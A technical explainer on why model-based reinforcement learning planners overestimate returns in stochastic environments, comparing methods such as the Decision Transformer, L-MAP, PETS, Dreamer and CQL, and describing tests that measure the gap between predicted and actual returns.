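When conditioned on the maximum return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the car ahead braked. The Trajectory Transformer's default search never crashed, but it did hardly better than imitation because it filters out low-probability futures so strictly that it has little left to choose from. When Villaflor and colleagues loosened this filter, the average return rose by 8.5 points, but the agent crashed in 8.3 per cent of runs, which a comparison of average returns alone would miss. The car ahead brakes in only half of the runs, so this is about one in six of the dangerous ones.

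The SPLT Transformer almost matched the best controller, so planning for the worst case lowered its performance very little here. This is plausible because the agent plans again at every step. The agent has to allow for braking only until the car ahead passes the place where it might brake, and can then speed up.

The next two tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. In the NoCrash benchmark, the agents learned from about 300,000 steps in one town and drove 25 routes through dense traffic in another. In the Leaderboard benchmark, which adds lane changes, motorways and pedestrians, the agents learned from about 1.2 million steps. The benchmark's total score combines route completion, collisions and other infractions.

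| Method | NoCrash success | NoCrash speed (m/s) | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 96.3% | 2.71 | 68.5 | 1.9 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 2.67 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Decision Transformer, maximum return | 92.0% | 2.72 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned by hand | 96.0% | 2.72 | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Imitation | 95.3% | 2.51 | 51.7 | 4.6 |
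| IQL | 99.0% | 2.84 | 66.5 | 2.1 |

IQL, which learns the values of actions and doesn't search, was safer and faster than the SPLT Transformer on NoCrash. On Leaderboard, the Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target return scored highest. Villaflor and colleagues call the best target return arbitrary and doubt that anyone could guess it without trying values in the test environment, which would be dangerous with real cars.

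These results are weaker evidence of optimism than those from the braking task. Each method was trained three times, and the SPLT Transformer's lead over imitation on NoCrash is smaller than the standard deviation of its score, 2.1 points. On Leaderboard, the differences among the top three methods are also within the variation between runs. The Decision Transformer with the maximum target return collided slightly less often there than the SPLT Transformer. Imitation collided most, although it doesn't aim for high returns. Many of the collisions must therefore have had causes other than overoptimistic planning.

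### Choosing by the worst case or by the average

A planner that chooses the action with the best worst-case return ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose one action has a 90 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 10 per cent chance of earning −1, while the other always earns 0. The planner compares −1 with 0 and takes the sure 0, giving up 89.9 on average. Averaging is also risky if the reward understates how bad a disaster is. An action that earns 2 in 99 per cent of cases and −100 otherwise averages 0.98, so a planner that averages prefers it to a sure 0.

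| Choice | Best single future | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or −10 (equal chance) against 6 or 4 (equal chance) | Risky | Safe | Safe |
| 100 (90%) or −1 (10%) against a sure 0 | Risky | Risky | Safe |
| 2 (99%) or −100 (1%) against a sure 0 | Risky | Risky | Safe |

A compromise is to average only the worst fraction of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Averaging the worst 20 per cent gives the risky actions in the three rows scores of −10, 49.5 and −3.1, so the planner accepts only the second.

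The worst case also depends on the model's errors. If the 16 world codes' predictions differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest would be about 1.8 too low on average. This bias is the optimizer's curse in reverse, and it grows with the number of codes. One implausible crash among the 16 futures can also make the planner reject a good plan. But a rare disaster without its own world code won't affect the choice, so choosing by the worst case doesn't guarantee safety.

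A builder can keep the SPLT Transformer's two models and replace the minimum over world codes with an average. The planner still picks the policy code before it knows which world code will apply, so it correctly averages over world codes first and then picks the policy code with the highest average. The average needs the probability of each world code, which the model doesn't learn directly. A training penalty pushes the codes towards equal use, but Villaflor and colleagues set its weight between 0.0001 and 0.01 so that the models wouldn't ignore the codes. If the car ahead brakes one time in ten but half of the codes stand for braking, an unweighted average would give braking a probability of 50 per cent.

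One remedy is to train another network to predict the world code from the history up to the start of the plan. As with the codes for tree search, the builder should check that the world codes don't contain information about the agent's own behaviour, because the world encoder receives the recorded actions as well as the states.

### Averaging over sampled futures

L-MAP, the planner in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, averages over outcomes instead of choosing the worst one. Each of its codes stands for a three-step macro-action. The planner samples several candidate macro-actions and, for each, several codes for what might follow. A tree search then averages the predicted returns for each macro-action. The agent executes only the first step before it plans again, so it can react to unexpected events.

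In the main test, random forces pushed simulated one-legged and two-legged robots as they moved. L-MAP had the highest average score across 12 datasets with moderate or strong forces. The middle column of the table gives each method's average on the six matching datasets for the same robots without random forces, which shows how much the forces lowered its score.

| Method | How it chooses | No random forces | Random forces | Loss |
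|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAP | Tree search with averages | 90.3 | 68.6 | 21.6 |
| CQL | Learned action values | 86.2 | 61.5 | 24.7 |
| IQL | Learned action values | 86.3 | 53.4 | 32.9 |
| TAP | Beam search over codes | 77.5 | 52.5 | 25.0 |
| 1R2R | Risk-averse learning with a model | 70.4 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | Beam search over futures | 87.7 | 46.3 | 41.4 |

The Trajectory Transformer fell from second place to last, as one would expect if its search relied on favourable forces. But random forces also make the task harder, and IQL, which does no search, lost 33 points. Optimism therefore probably explains only part of the Trajectory Transformer's loss. L-MAP came first on only six of the 12 datasets, with 1R2R first on four and CQL on two.

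L-MAP did well on two other stochastic tasks. In a currency exchange task with fluctuating rates, it scored 106.8, compared with 94.0 for CQL and 79.3 for the Trajectory Transformer. In a simulated HIV treatment task where the drugs' effectiveness varied, L-MAP scored 59.1, about the same as CQL at 59.7, and the Trajectory Transformer scored 54.5.

Some of L-MAP's advantage comes from assigning codes without the return, as described earlier. Under strong random forces, including the return lowered L-MAP's score from 68.7 to 57.7. Shortening the plan from nine steps to three lowered the score by a similar amount, to 57.5. The tests didn't include a version of L-MAP that keeps the best sampled outcome instead of averaging, so they don't show how much averaging contributes.

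Averaging can be useful even in a deterministic environment, because a code usually covers several slightly different situations, which can lead to different results. In recordings of the one-legged robot without random forces, the same code was still followed by several different codes on different occasions. A planner that picks the best continuation would be acting as if it could choose which of these situations it is in.

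*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends L-MAP to tasks where part of the apparent randomness comes from a hidden fact. In its version of the robot task, each episode has its own level of random force, which the agent can't observe. The planner, I-TAP, uses the last 18 steps to infer that level, then averages over the forces that remain unpredictable. It removes the long-term return from the model's input but keeps the rewards of past steps, which help identify the conditions.

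In the reported scores, I-TAP leads L-MAP by an average of about 5 points with no random forces and 7 with the strongest. It also stayed ahead at force levels missing from the training data. Across those levels, on the datasets with the most mixed behaviour, I-TAP averaged 70.7, L-MAP 65.4 and the Decision Transformer 38.9.

Luo and colleagues also removed the search and let the model choose actions directly, which lowered performance in every case, but less in deterministic tasks. Looking two macro-actions ahead let a planner with a history of 18 steps match one with 36, so search can partly make up for a shorter history. Search and longer histories both take time. When the planner compared 32 candidates over a long horizon, lengthening the history from 3 steps to 36 raised the time per decision from about 0.09 to 0.35 seconds.

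## What ensembles, added noise and pessimism correct

Many agents already include safeguards against overestimating plans, such as several models instead of one, random latent states, or deliberately low value estimates. Researchers designed most of these safeguards to correct errors from limited data. A safeguard can correct those errors and still leave an agent that counts on favourable outcomes.

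### Why an ensemble can agree on the wrong prediction

An ensemble is a group of models that each learn from a different random sample of the same recordings. The models tend to disagree in situations with little data, so a planner can use their disagreement as a sign that their predictions are unreliable there. With plenty of data they agree, even if the outcome is random.

Suppose again that the car ahead is equally likely to be standing still or travelling at 10 metres per second in the next state. A deterministic network that minimises the squared error predicts the average, 5. If several such networks each learn from 100 recordings, their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 10,000 recordings, this falls to about 0.05, but the real speeds still have a standard deviation of 5. More data therefore brings the ensemble's predictions closer to 5, a speed the car never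 has.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compares four kinds of model for its planner, PETS. The probabilistic networks output the mean and variance of a bell curve over possible next states.

| Model | Represents random outcomes | Represents lack of data |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic network | No | No |
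| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes |
| One probabilistic network | Yes | No |
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes |

On four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot run, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks, and single deterministic networks. But the physics in these tasks isn't random, so the ranking reflects how well the models handle limited data more than how well they handle chance.

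They also tested the effect of randomness by adding noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20 per cent of the permitted range. The probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than the deterministic networks, although the results appear only as graphs.

Noise of this kind has a single peak, so a bell curve fits it well. On the three-lane road, the obstacle is in the left or the right lane with equal probability. A bell curve with the correct mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 puts it nearest the middle lane 38 per cent of the time and nearest each side lane 31 per cent of the time. A planner that samples from this curve rates the middle lane as the most dangerous, although it is the only safe one. An ensemble doesn't help, because every network fits the same curve. The model needs a distribution with several peaks, or a code for each outcome.

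### How PETS averages over sampled futures

PETS evaluates each candidate action sequence in three steps:

1. It makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one to a network in an ensemble of five.
2. For each particle, it draws a next state from the network's prediction for the first action, then continues from that state with the second action, and so on.
3. It adds up the rewards along each particle's path and averages the totals over all 20.

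The planner then generates new candidates similar to those with the highest averages and scores them the same way. After a few rounds, the agent executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

PETS averages over outcomes before it picks the best action sequence, which is the right order for an open-loop plan. Like a search with chance nodes, it also avoids confounding, because it samples each state before giving the model the next action. It avoids confounding only if the state contains everything that influenced the recorded actions.

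Two errors remain. The planner undervalues situations in which the agent could react to what happens, because every particle follows the same fixed action sequence. A sample of 20 particles can also miss a rare event, as a short tree search can. A crash with a probability of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of appearing in none of the 20, so a planner that compares hundreds of sequences will favour those whose particles happened to miss it.

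In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the choice of model mattered more than how the planner carried uncertainty forward. Particles performed only slightly better than simpler methods, such as passing on just the average state. With action noise on the pole-balancing task, however, the planner generally had to carry the uncertainty forward to perform consistently.

When each particle keeps the same network throughout, the variance among particles that share a network measures randomness, while the variance between the networks' averages measures lack of data. An agent that explores wherever its predictions are uncertain needs this distinction. Otherwise, it may keep returning to random events, such as dice rolls, after it has learned all it can about them.

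### Penalties for uncertain predictions

An agent that learns only from recordings can't collect more data where its model is weak. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method of the same name that makes such an agent avoid those situations by lowering the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains, MOPO starts from a proof that a policy's true return is at least its predicted return minus a term for the model's error. That error is unknown in practice, so MOPO estimates it from the ensemble.

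According to the theory, the agent does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. If the model is perfect, u is 0 everywhere and the agent finds the best policy.

When outcomes are random, the usual estimate of u reflects that randomness as well as model error. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) follows MOPO in using the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of an ensemble of probabilistic networks. A perfect network still predicts a standard deviation above 0 for a random outcome, so the method penalises randomness even when the model has no error.

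Suppose one action earns 10 on average and leads to a next state with a standard deviation of 4, while another always earns 8. With λ = 1, the scores are 6 and 8, so the agent picks the second action and earns 2 less on average. The chemotherapy paper reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings include expert behaviour. Excessive penalties are one possible reason.

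A builder can choose to penalise only predictions that are unreliable for lack of data, which discourages the policy from exploiting them. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) takes this approach to train policies for real robots from recordings. But if the recordings contain many examples of close following, the penalty for it is almost 0 and does not correct a deterministic model's overestimate of its value.

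Neither version of the penalty helps on the three-lane road. The obstacle's position is equally uncertain whichever lane the car takes, so the penalty lowers every lane's score by the same amount and the planner still chooses a dangerous one.

### Adding noise to an imagined game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tested the effect of changing the amount of randomness in a learned model. In their task, based on the video game Doom, an agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The model learned from 10,000 games played with random actions, and the agent then trained entirely inside the model.

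The model predicts several possible next states with their probabilities, and a temperature τ controls how it samples from them. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10 per cent chance of shooting, a temperature of 0.1 reduces that chance to less than one in a billion, while a temperature of 1.15 increases it to about 13 per cent.

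| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model is nearly deterministic and its monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. The agent learns nothing about dodging and does slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which averages 210.

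At a temperature of 1, the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged, but the agent still survives 277 steps longer in the model than in the real game. The model's mistakes probably account for much of this gap. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw agents move in ways that stopped fireballs from forming or made them vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Extra noise makes such tricks less reliable, so the agent depends on them less.

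The two benefits have different causes. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 restores outcomes that the model had left out. Raising it further makes the model more random than its own estimates of the game, which adds a safety margin. The margin is hard to set without testing in the real environment. A small optimism gap doesn't identify the best policy. The gap is closest to 0 at a temperature of 1.30, but the agent trained at that temperature survives 339 fewer steps in the real game than the one trained at 1.15.

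### Random latent states

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built randomness into the latent state of their agent, PlaNet. The latent state has two parts:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)

The deterministic part h takes in the agent's previous action a and carries information forward over many steps. The model draws the random part s from a distribution that depends on h, so the same actions can lead to different futures.

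To test whether both parts were necessary, they trained one version with only the deterministic part and another with only the random part. The full model did best on all six simulated control tasks, in which the agent saw only camera images. The random part mattered more, and they report that the agent didn't learn without it.

The physics in these tasks is deterministic, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned randomness in the environment. Hafner and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the comparison doesn't distinguish between. The images don't fully reveal the starting state, so the tasks may look random to the agent. The noise may also favour plans that still work when something goes slightly wrong, as it did in the Doom experiment.

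### Why sampling doesn't help if the planner keeps the best sample

PlaNet can represent several futures, but its planner tests each candidate action sequence on only one of them. In each round, the planner draws 1,000 sequences, samples one future for each, and keeps the 100 sequences with the highest predicted rewards. It then draws new sequences similar to those 100. After ten rounds, it uses the average of the last 100 it kept.

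If half of the 1,000 candidates in the earlier example take the risky action (10 or −10) and half take the safe one (6 or 4), about 250 draw a reward of 10, and all 100 places go to candidates from this group. The next round then consists almost entirely of risky candidates. New draws in each round don't correct this, because an action with a large spread of outcomes keeps producing lucky samples.

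With 20 futures per candidate, as in PETS, a risky candidate must win in at least 16 of them to average 6 or more, which is enough to beat nearly all of the safe ones. The chance of this is 0.6 per cent, so only about three of the best 100 candidates are risky. The difference comes from averaging each candidate's futures before choosing, since the model is the same in both cases.

Hafner and colleagues found one future per action sequence sufficient and used the computing time to test more sequences instead. This is reasonable for their six tasks, where chance plays little part. The same planner should sample more futures per sequence if it is used in traffic.

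### Double estimators

Agents that learn the values of actions can also select lucky errors. In Q-learning, the training target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum over estimated action values causes the optimizer's curse, and the error then spreads to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives an example in which all m actions have the same true value and each estimate's error is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The maximum is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

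Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates, Q₁, to choose the next action and another, Q₂, to evaluate it:

r + γ Q₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′))

Here argmax is the action with the highest value. If the errors in Q₁ and Q₂ are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate an action's value because Q₁ happens to overestimate it. In the example with equal actions, the average error falls to 0.

Errors in deep networks are rarely independent. Double DQN, a common version of double Q-learning, chooses an action with one network and evaluates it with an older copy of the same network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy. Another version trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports that this second version has been very successful at limiting the build-up of errors in agents that control continuous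 movements.

A double estimator can remove the optimism gap and still leave a bad decision. In the coin bet, a right guess pays 10, a wrong guess costs 10, and declining pays 1. Suppose the planner chooses a guess from one sampled flip and evaluates it on a second, independent flip. The predicted value averages 0, which matches what the agent earns on average. But the guess looked better than declining on the first flip, so the agent still takes the bet and earns an average of 1 less than if it had declined.

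Double estimators don't remove confounding either. They cancel errors that differ between the two estimates, but confounding affects both in the same way. In the forest with two bears, suppose a builder trains two MuZero-style models on separate halves of the recordings. If the recorded agent made the right choice 90 per cent of the time, both models predict 0.85 for "visit, then hug". Choosing a plan with one model and evaluating it with the other still gives 0.85.

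### Pessimism that hides the gap

CQL lowers the values of actions that are unusual in the recordings. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term to training that lowers the values of actions the new policy prefers and raises those of recorded actions. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the learned value of a policy is no higher than its true value.

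This deals with overestimates of actions that the data hardly covers. It doesn't measure how much an action's result depended on luck. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the amount by which CQL lowers a state's value, apart from approximation errors, depends on

Σ (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s)

where π is the new policy and β is the behaviour policy. Russo uses the same quantity to measure how much success conditioning changes a policy. It is 0 when the new policy copies the old one, so CQL barely lowers the value of a gamble that the recorded agent took all the time. Its success on the gambling task came from averaging wins and losses, which would have worked without the pessimism.

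When the estimates are confounded, pessimism can make them look trustworthy without improving the choice. Suppose a confounded model predicts 0.85 for visiting the forest and 0.6 for staying at home, but an agent that visits the forest and reacts correctly to the bear earns only 0.5. If the builder subtracts 0.4 from both predictions, they become 0.45 and 0.2, and the agent still goes to the forest. It earns 0.05 more than predicted, so the optimism gap is negative, but it earns 0.1 less than it would have at home.

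A penalty that depends on the recordings can make the choice worse. Suppose the recorded agent visited the forest 90 per cent of the time. The quantity in the formula is then 0.11 for a policy that always visits and 9 for one that always stays at home. With a weight of 0.05, the penalised values are about 0.84 for the forest and 0.15 for home. Staying at home has the higher true value, but the penalty has increased the forest's lead from 0.25 to 0.69.

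The same reasoning applies when people generated the data. Human drivers may have kept accelerating only when they could see the road ahead was clear. If the sensors didn't record what the drivers saw, accelerating looks safe and is common in the data, so CQL is unlikely to lower its value much.

Recent work mostly tries to make these methods less pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces CQL's one-step training target with a target that uses several recorded steps, which keeps the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. The method consistently outperformed one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded tasks. Most D4RL tasks have deterministic physics, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the method handles random outcomes.

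### Deterministic and random latents in recent agents

TD-MPC and Dreamer, two of the leading families of agents with latent models, treat randomness differently. TD-MPC2 predicts the next latent state with a deterministic network and uses those predictions to search over action sequences. Dreamer, which developed from PlaNet, uses a latent state with a random part. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) describes Dreamer as a model of stochastic, partly observed environments and TD-MPC as a model of deterministic, fully observed ones.

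*Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, partly because it handles many tasks with the same settings. But *Valdi* (2026) points out that TD-MPC2 predicts a single state, which doesn't explicitly represent an ambiguous future. TD-MPC2's training also includes the extra loss that some MuZero-style agents use. This loss compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next observation, so it can bring back the averaging error.

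The current version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, represents the random part with discrete categories, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains. It can therefore represent separate outcomes, such as a car that brakes and one that doesn't, without blending them. Dreamer also trains a policy on many imagined sequences instead of searching for the best imagined future when it acts, so a lucky draw is only one training example among many.

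Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, tested whether random latents would improve an agent similar to TD-MPC2. Their agent, DC-MPC, represents each situation with codes from a fixed list and predicts a probability for each possible next code. It learned faster than versions with deterministic predictions, and adding the same latent states to TD-MPC2 improved it too. Random latents without codes sometimes helped on movement tasks but did much worse on object manipulation.

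These were standard benchmarks without added noise, and Scannell and colleagues describe the result as a benefit in deterministic environments. DC-MPC also stops sampling outcomes when it plans. It takes the probability-weighted average of the codes at each step, because sampling would add unwanted noise to the search. If braking and accelerating were equally likely and had the codes −1 and 1, it would plan with 0. In a stochastic environment, DC-MPC would therefore have the same averaging error as an expectation model, even if its network had learned the correct probabilities.

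Tests with controlled noise show that random latents alone don't make an agent robust. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) added noise to the actions of a simulated running robot whose observations arrived up to ten steps late. A version of Dreamer designed for delays did best under strong noise, while another version, Stack-Dreamer, performed poorly even under mild noise. Because the observations were also delayed, these differences can't be attributed to the noise alone.

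In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) added several kinds of randomness to four Atari games. They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, a similar agent built on a Transformer, with three training runs for each setting. The table shows average scores without and with random events that don't depend on the agent's action.

| Game | Random event | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A quarter of hits on blocks don't count | 60.7 → 13.8 | 24.2 → 16.4 |
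| Boxing | The two boxers occasionally swap colours | 84.2 → 43.0 | 86.2 → 54.7 |
| Gopher | Some attempts to fill holes fail | 3,235 → 11,334 | 3,812 → 951 |
| BankHeist | The robber occasionally jumps to another city | 562 → 664 | 1,016 → 468 |

In Breakout, DreamerV3's score fell by far more than the quarter one might expect from the cancelled hits alone. But its score without random events had a standard deviation of 41.9 across runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Barsainyan and colleagues say that performance dropped to 15 per cent of the original, but by their own figures it dropped to 23 per cent for DreamerV3 and 68 per cent for STORM.

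DreamerV3's higher score in Gopher came from exploiting a quirk in how the random event cancelled rewards. In BankHeist, it often stayed near the city gates, where it could avoid much of the added difficulty. Neither result is evidence that its model learned the right probabilities.

Barsainyan and colleagues tested the models directly by repeating one action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist, with and without the random jumps. The jumps raised the variance of the real states by about 300, but the variance predicted by either model rose by less than 0.02. They treat this difference as a ratio when they conclude that the models underestimate the variance "by 300×". The test is also small, since 1,000 steps with a jump probability of 0.001 per step contain about one jump on average. A single jump changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so some of the measured variance may reflect a lasting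 change of city, which a model can predict well once the jump has happened.

STORI didn't include an agent with deterministic latents, so it can't show whether random latents reduced the damage. It also didn't compare scores with the returns the agents had predicted. An agent may score badly under noise because the game is harder, because its model is inaccurate, or because it overestimates risky actions, and scores alone don't distinguish these causes.

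## Testing a trained agent for overestimated plans

To find an overestimate, a builder has to record the score the planner predicted as well as the score the trained agent earned. The builder then has to look for the cause by changing one part of the agent or the task at a time. These tests require a simulator or another setting where the agent can fail safely.

### Measure the gap on fresh episodes

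The builder first records the predicted value when the agent chooses. This is the final value of the chosen action in a tree search, the predicted return of the selected trajectory for a trajectory generator, and the target return for a return-conditioned policy. In a tree search, the value network's output before the search isn't enough, because it leaves out any overestimate the search adds.

The agent then plays many new episodes from the same starting situation, and the builder averages the returns. The average can't include episodes that the builder used to pick the best version of the agent, since that version was probably lucky in them.

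Suppose an agent in the forest with two bears predicts a return of 0.85 and then averages 0.42 over 100 episodes. If the returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The gap is 0.43, or 8.6 standard errors, so bad luck in the test can't plausibly explain it. A gap of 0.05 would be one standard error, and the builder would need 400 episodes for the same gap to equal two standard errors.

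If the predictions differ between episodes, the builder subtracts each episode's return from the prediction for that episode, then calculates the average and standard error of the differences. Predictions from several moments in one episode are checked against the same random outcomes, so they don't count as separate tests.

The prediction and the return must also cover the same rewards. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step forever has a value of 100. If the builder stops the test after 100 steps, the discounted return is about 63, and the gap of about 37 comes entirely from stopping early.

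A planner that replans may not carry out the plan it scored, so it helps to also run the original plan without replanning and measure a second gap, between what the planner predicted and what the plan earns. In the forest, "visit, then hug" earns 0.25 if the agent hugs every bear, which is 0.60 less than predicted. This gap measures the planner's error about the plan itself, whereas the first gap measures its error about how well the agent will do when it can replan.

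The builder also has to make the agent take the alternative and average those returns, because neither gap shows whether the agent made a bad choice. If staying at home earns 0.6 on average, the agent loses 0.18 per episode by going to the forest, which earns 0.42. If every alternative earned less than 0.42, the overestimate would have done no harm here.

Detecting rare disasters takes more episodes than these calculations suggest. A crash that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 episodes, and the standard deviation of the returns then does not reflect the risk. With 95 per cent confidence, 300 episodes without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 1 per cent.

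### Split the returns into decisions and chance

The next test restarts the environment many times from the same state with new random seeds, while the builder fixes the agent's first action. After repeating this for each action, the builder can split the variance of the return G:

Var(G) = Var(E[G | a]) + E[Var(G | a)]

The first part measures how much the average return differs between actions a, so it comes from the decision. The second measures how much the return varies when the action stays the same. It comes from chance, provided the agent chooses its later actions deterministically.

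Suppose the agent picks the earlier risky action (10 or −10) and safe action (6 or 4) equally often. Their average returns are 0 and 5, so the choice of action contributes a variance of 6.25. Chance contributes another 50.5, the average of 100 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. The choice therefore accounts for only 11 per cent of the total variance of 56.75, even though the safe action returns 5 more on average.

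With few restarts, the two actions' averages also differ by chance. In this example, ten restarts per action would add about 2.5 to the decision part. This amount equals the sum of the two actions' variances divided by four times the number of restarts per action. The builder can subtract it or reduce it by restarting more often.

For longer episodes, Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split each return step by step:

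G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [ A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here V(s₀) is the average return from the start. A is the advantage of the agent's action, called skill. B is luck, the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. If the reward is random, its difference from the average reward also counts as luck.

If the agent in the forest makes the right choice with 90 per cent of bears, its average return is 0.425. Meeting a teddy raises the expected return to 0.9, so the luck is 0.475. Hugging the teddy earns 1, so the skill is 0.1. The average return, luck and skill add up to the return of 1. Over many episodes, luck accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in this agent's returns and its decisions account for 20 per cent.

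The split depends on what the builder holds fixed. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors against a machine that moves at random. If the player also moves at random, the average result is 0 for every machine move, so the variance of these averages is 0 even though the machine's move matters in every game. If the builder fixes the player's move instead, the average is again 0 for each move, because all the variance comes from the combination of the two moves.

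Cloud and Laber also analysed about 150,000 hands of poker played against the program DeepStack. For most players, the cards alone explained at most 2 per cent of the variance in profit per hand. They attribute most of the rest to the players' own randomness and its interaction with the cards, and warn that the small percentage doesn't mean luck was unimportant. Anyone testing an agent should therefore fix the action and vary the chance events, as in the first formula, and not ignore chance just because its average effect is small.

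Restarting from a saved state can also hide uncertainty that the agent faces. If the driver ahead has already decided to brake, the saved state includes that decision, so the car ahead brakes in every restart, even though its braking is still uncertain to the agent driving behind it. The builder therefore has to resample the hidden facts for each restart, using their probabilities given what the agent has observed.

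If returns hardly vary after the same actions, random outcomes can't explain a large optimism gap. The cause must then be an error in the model, the value network or the search.

### Change one setting at a time

**Environment noise.** A useful change adds noise without altering any average. For example, the builder can change the risky action's rewards from 10 or −10 to 20 or −20. A correct planner still predicts 5 and takes the safe action, but one that keeps the best generated future raises its prediction from 10 to 20. Sticky actions are less suitable for this test because they also make the task harder, which changes the true value.

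This kind of noise reveals confounding only if the recorded agent saw the outcome and reacted to it. To test for confounding, the builder can retrain the model on data from an agent that acts at random. In the forest, this lowers the predicted value of "visit, then hug" from 0.85 to its true value of 0.25.

**Search depth.** Confounding makes the prediction jump once the search is deep enough for the plan to include a reaction to an outcome, as in the forest, where it rises from 0.425 to 0.85. Ordinary prediction errors usually grow more gradually.

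The builder should plot the predicted and actual returns against the number of simulations. If more simulations raise the predicted return but lower the actual return, the search is exploiting errors, though the plot doesn't identify their source.

**Target return.** For a return-conditioned policy, the builder raises the target in small steps and measures the average return at each one. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, raising the target from 0.9 to 1 lowers the average return from 0.9 to 0.1. A sharp fall in average return as the target nears the highest recorded returns suggests that the policy is copying lucky episodes. Even in a deterministic task, the average return can fall when the target is above every recorded return, because the policy has no examples to copy.

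Taking more samples per action reduces the overestimate only if the planner averages them before it chooses. The number of candidate plans has to stay the same in this test, since adding candidates makes the overestimate larger.

### Replace the learned model

The most informative change is to replace the learned model with the true simulator while keeping the policy network, value network and search the same. If the gap disappears, the learned model caused it; otherwise, the error lies in the search or the value network.

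The simulator must not give the search the random outcomes that the agent is about to meet, which happens if the builder copies the simulator together with the state of its random number generator. In the coin bet, an agent with this information would earn 10 every time.

A simulator can leak hidden information in the same way. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found that MuZero's score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled when it searched with the simulator, using 625 simulations. They warn that the simulator contains facts the agent can't observe, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so the gain may be larger than any realistic model could achieve.

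A true simulator also acts as a deterministic model if the search tree stores the first sampled outcome of an action and reuses it in every later simulation. Suppose staying at home earns 0.6, while visiting the forest earns 1 if the agent meets a teddy and 0 if it meets a grizzly, with equal probability. Half of the searches sample a teddy, predict 1 and choose the forest. The others sample a grizzly, predict 0.6 and stay at home. The average prediction is 0.8, but the agent earns only 0.55 on average. Preventing this requires chance nodes or a new sample each time the search tries the action.

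A poor score with a perfect model doesn't prove that the planner is too optimistic, because the search may simply have missed the good plans. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely this is for a chain in which one of ten actions leads onwards at each step and the others lead to a dead end. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences finds a good one 63 per cent of the time when the plan has three steps. With ten steps, the probability is about one in ten million.

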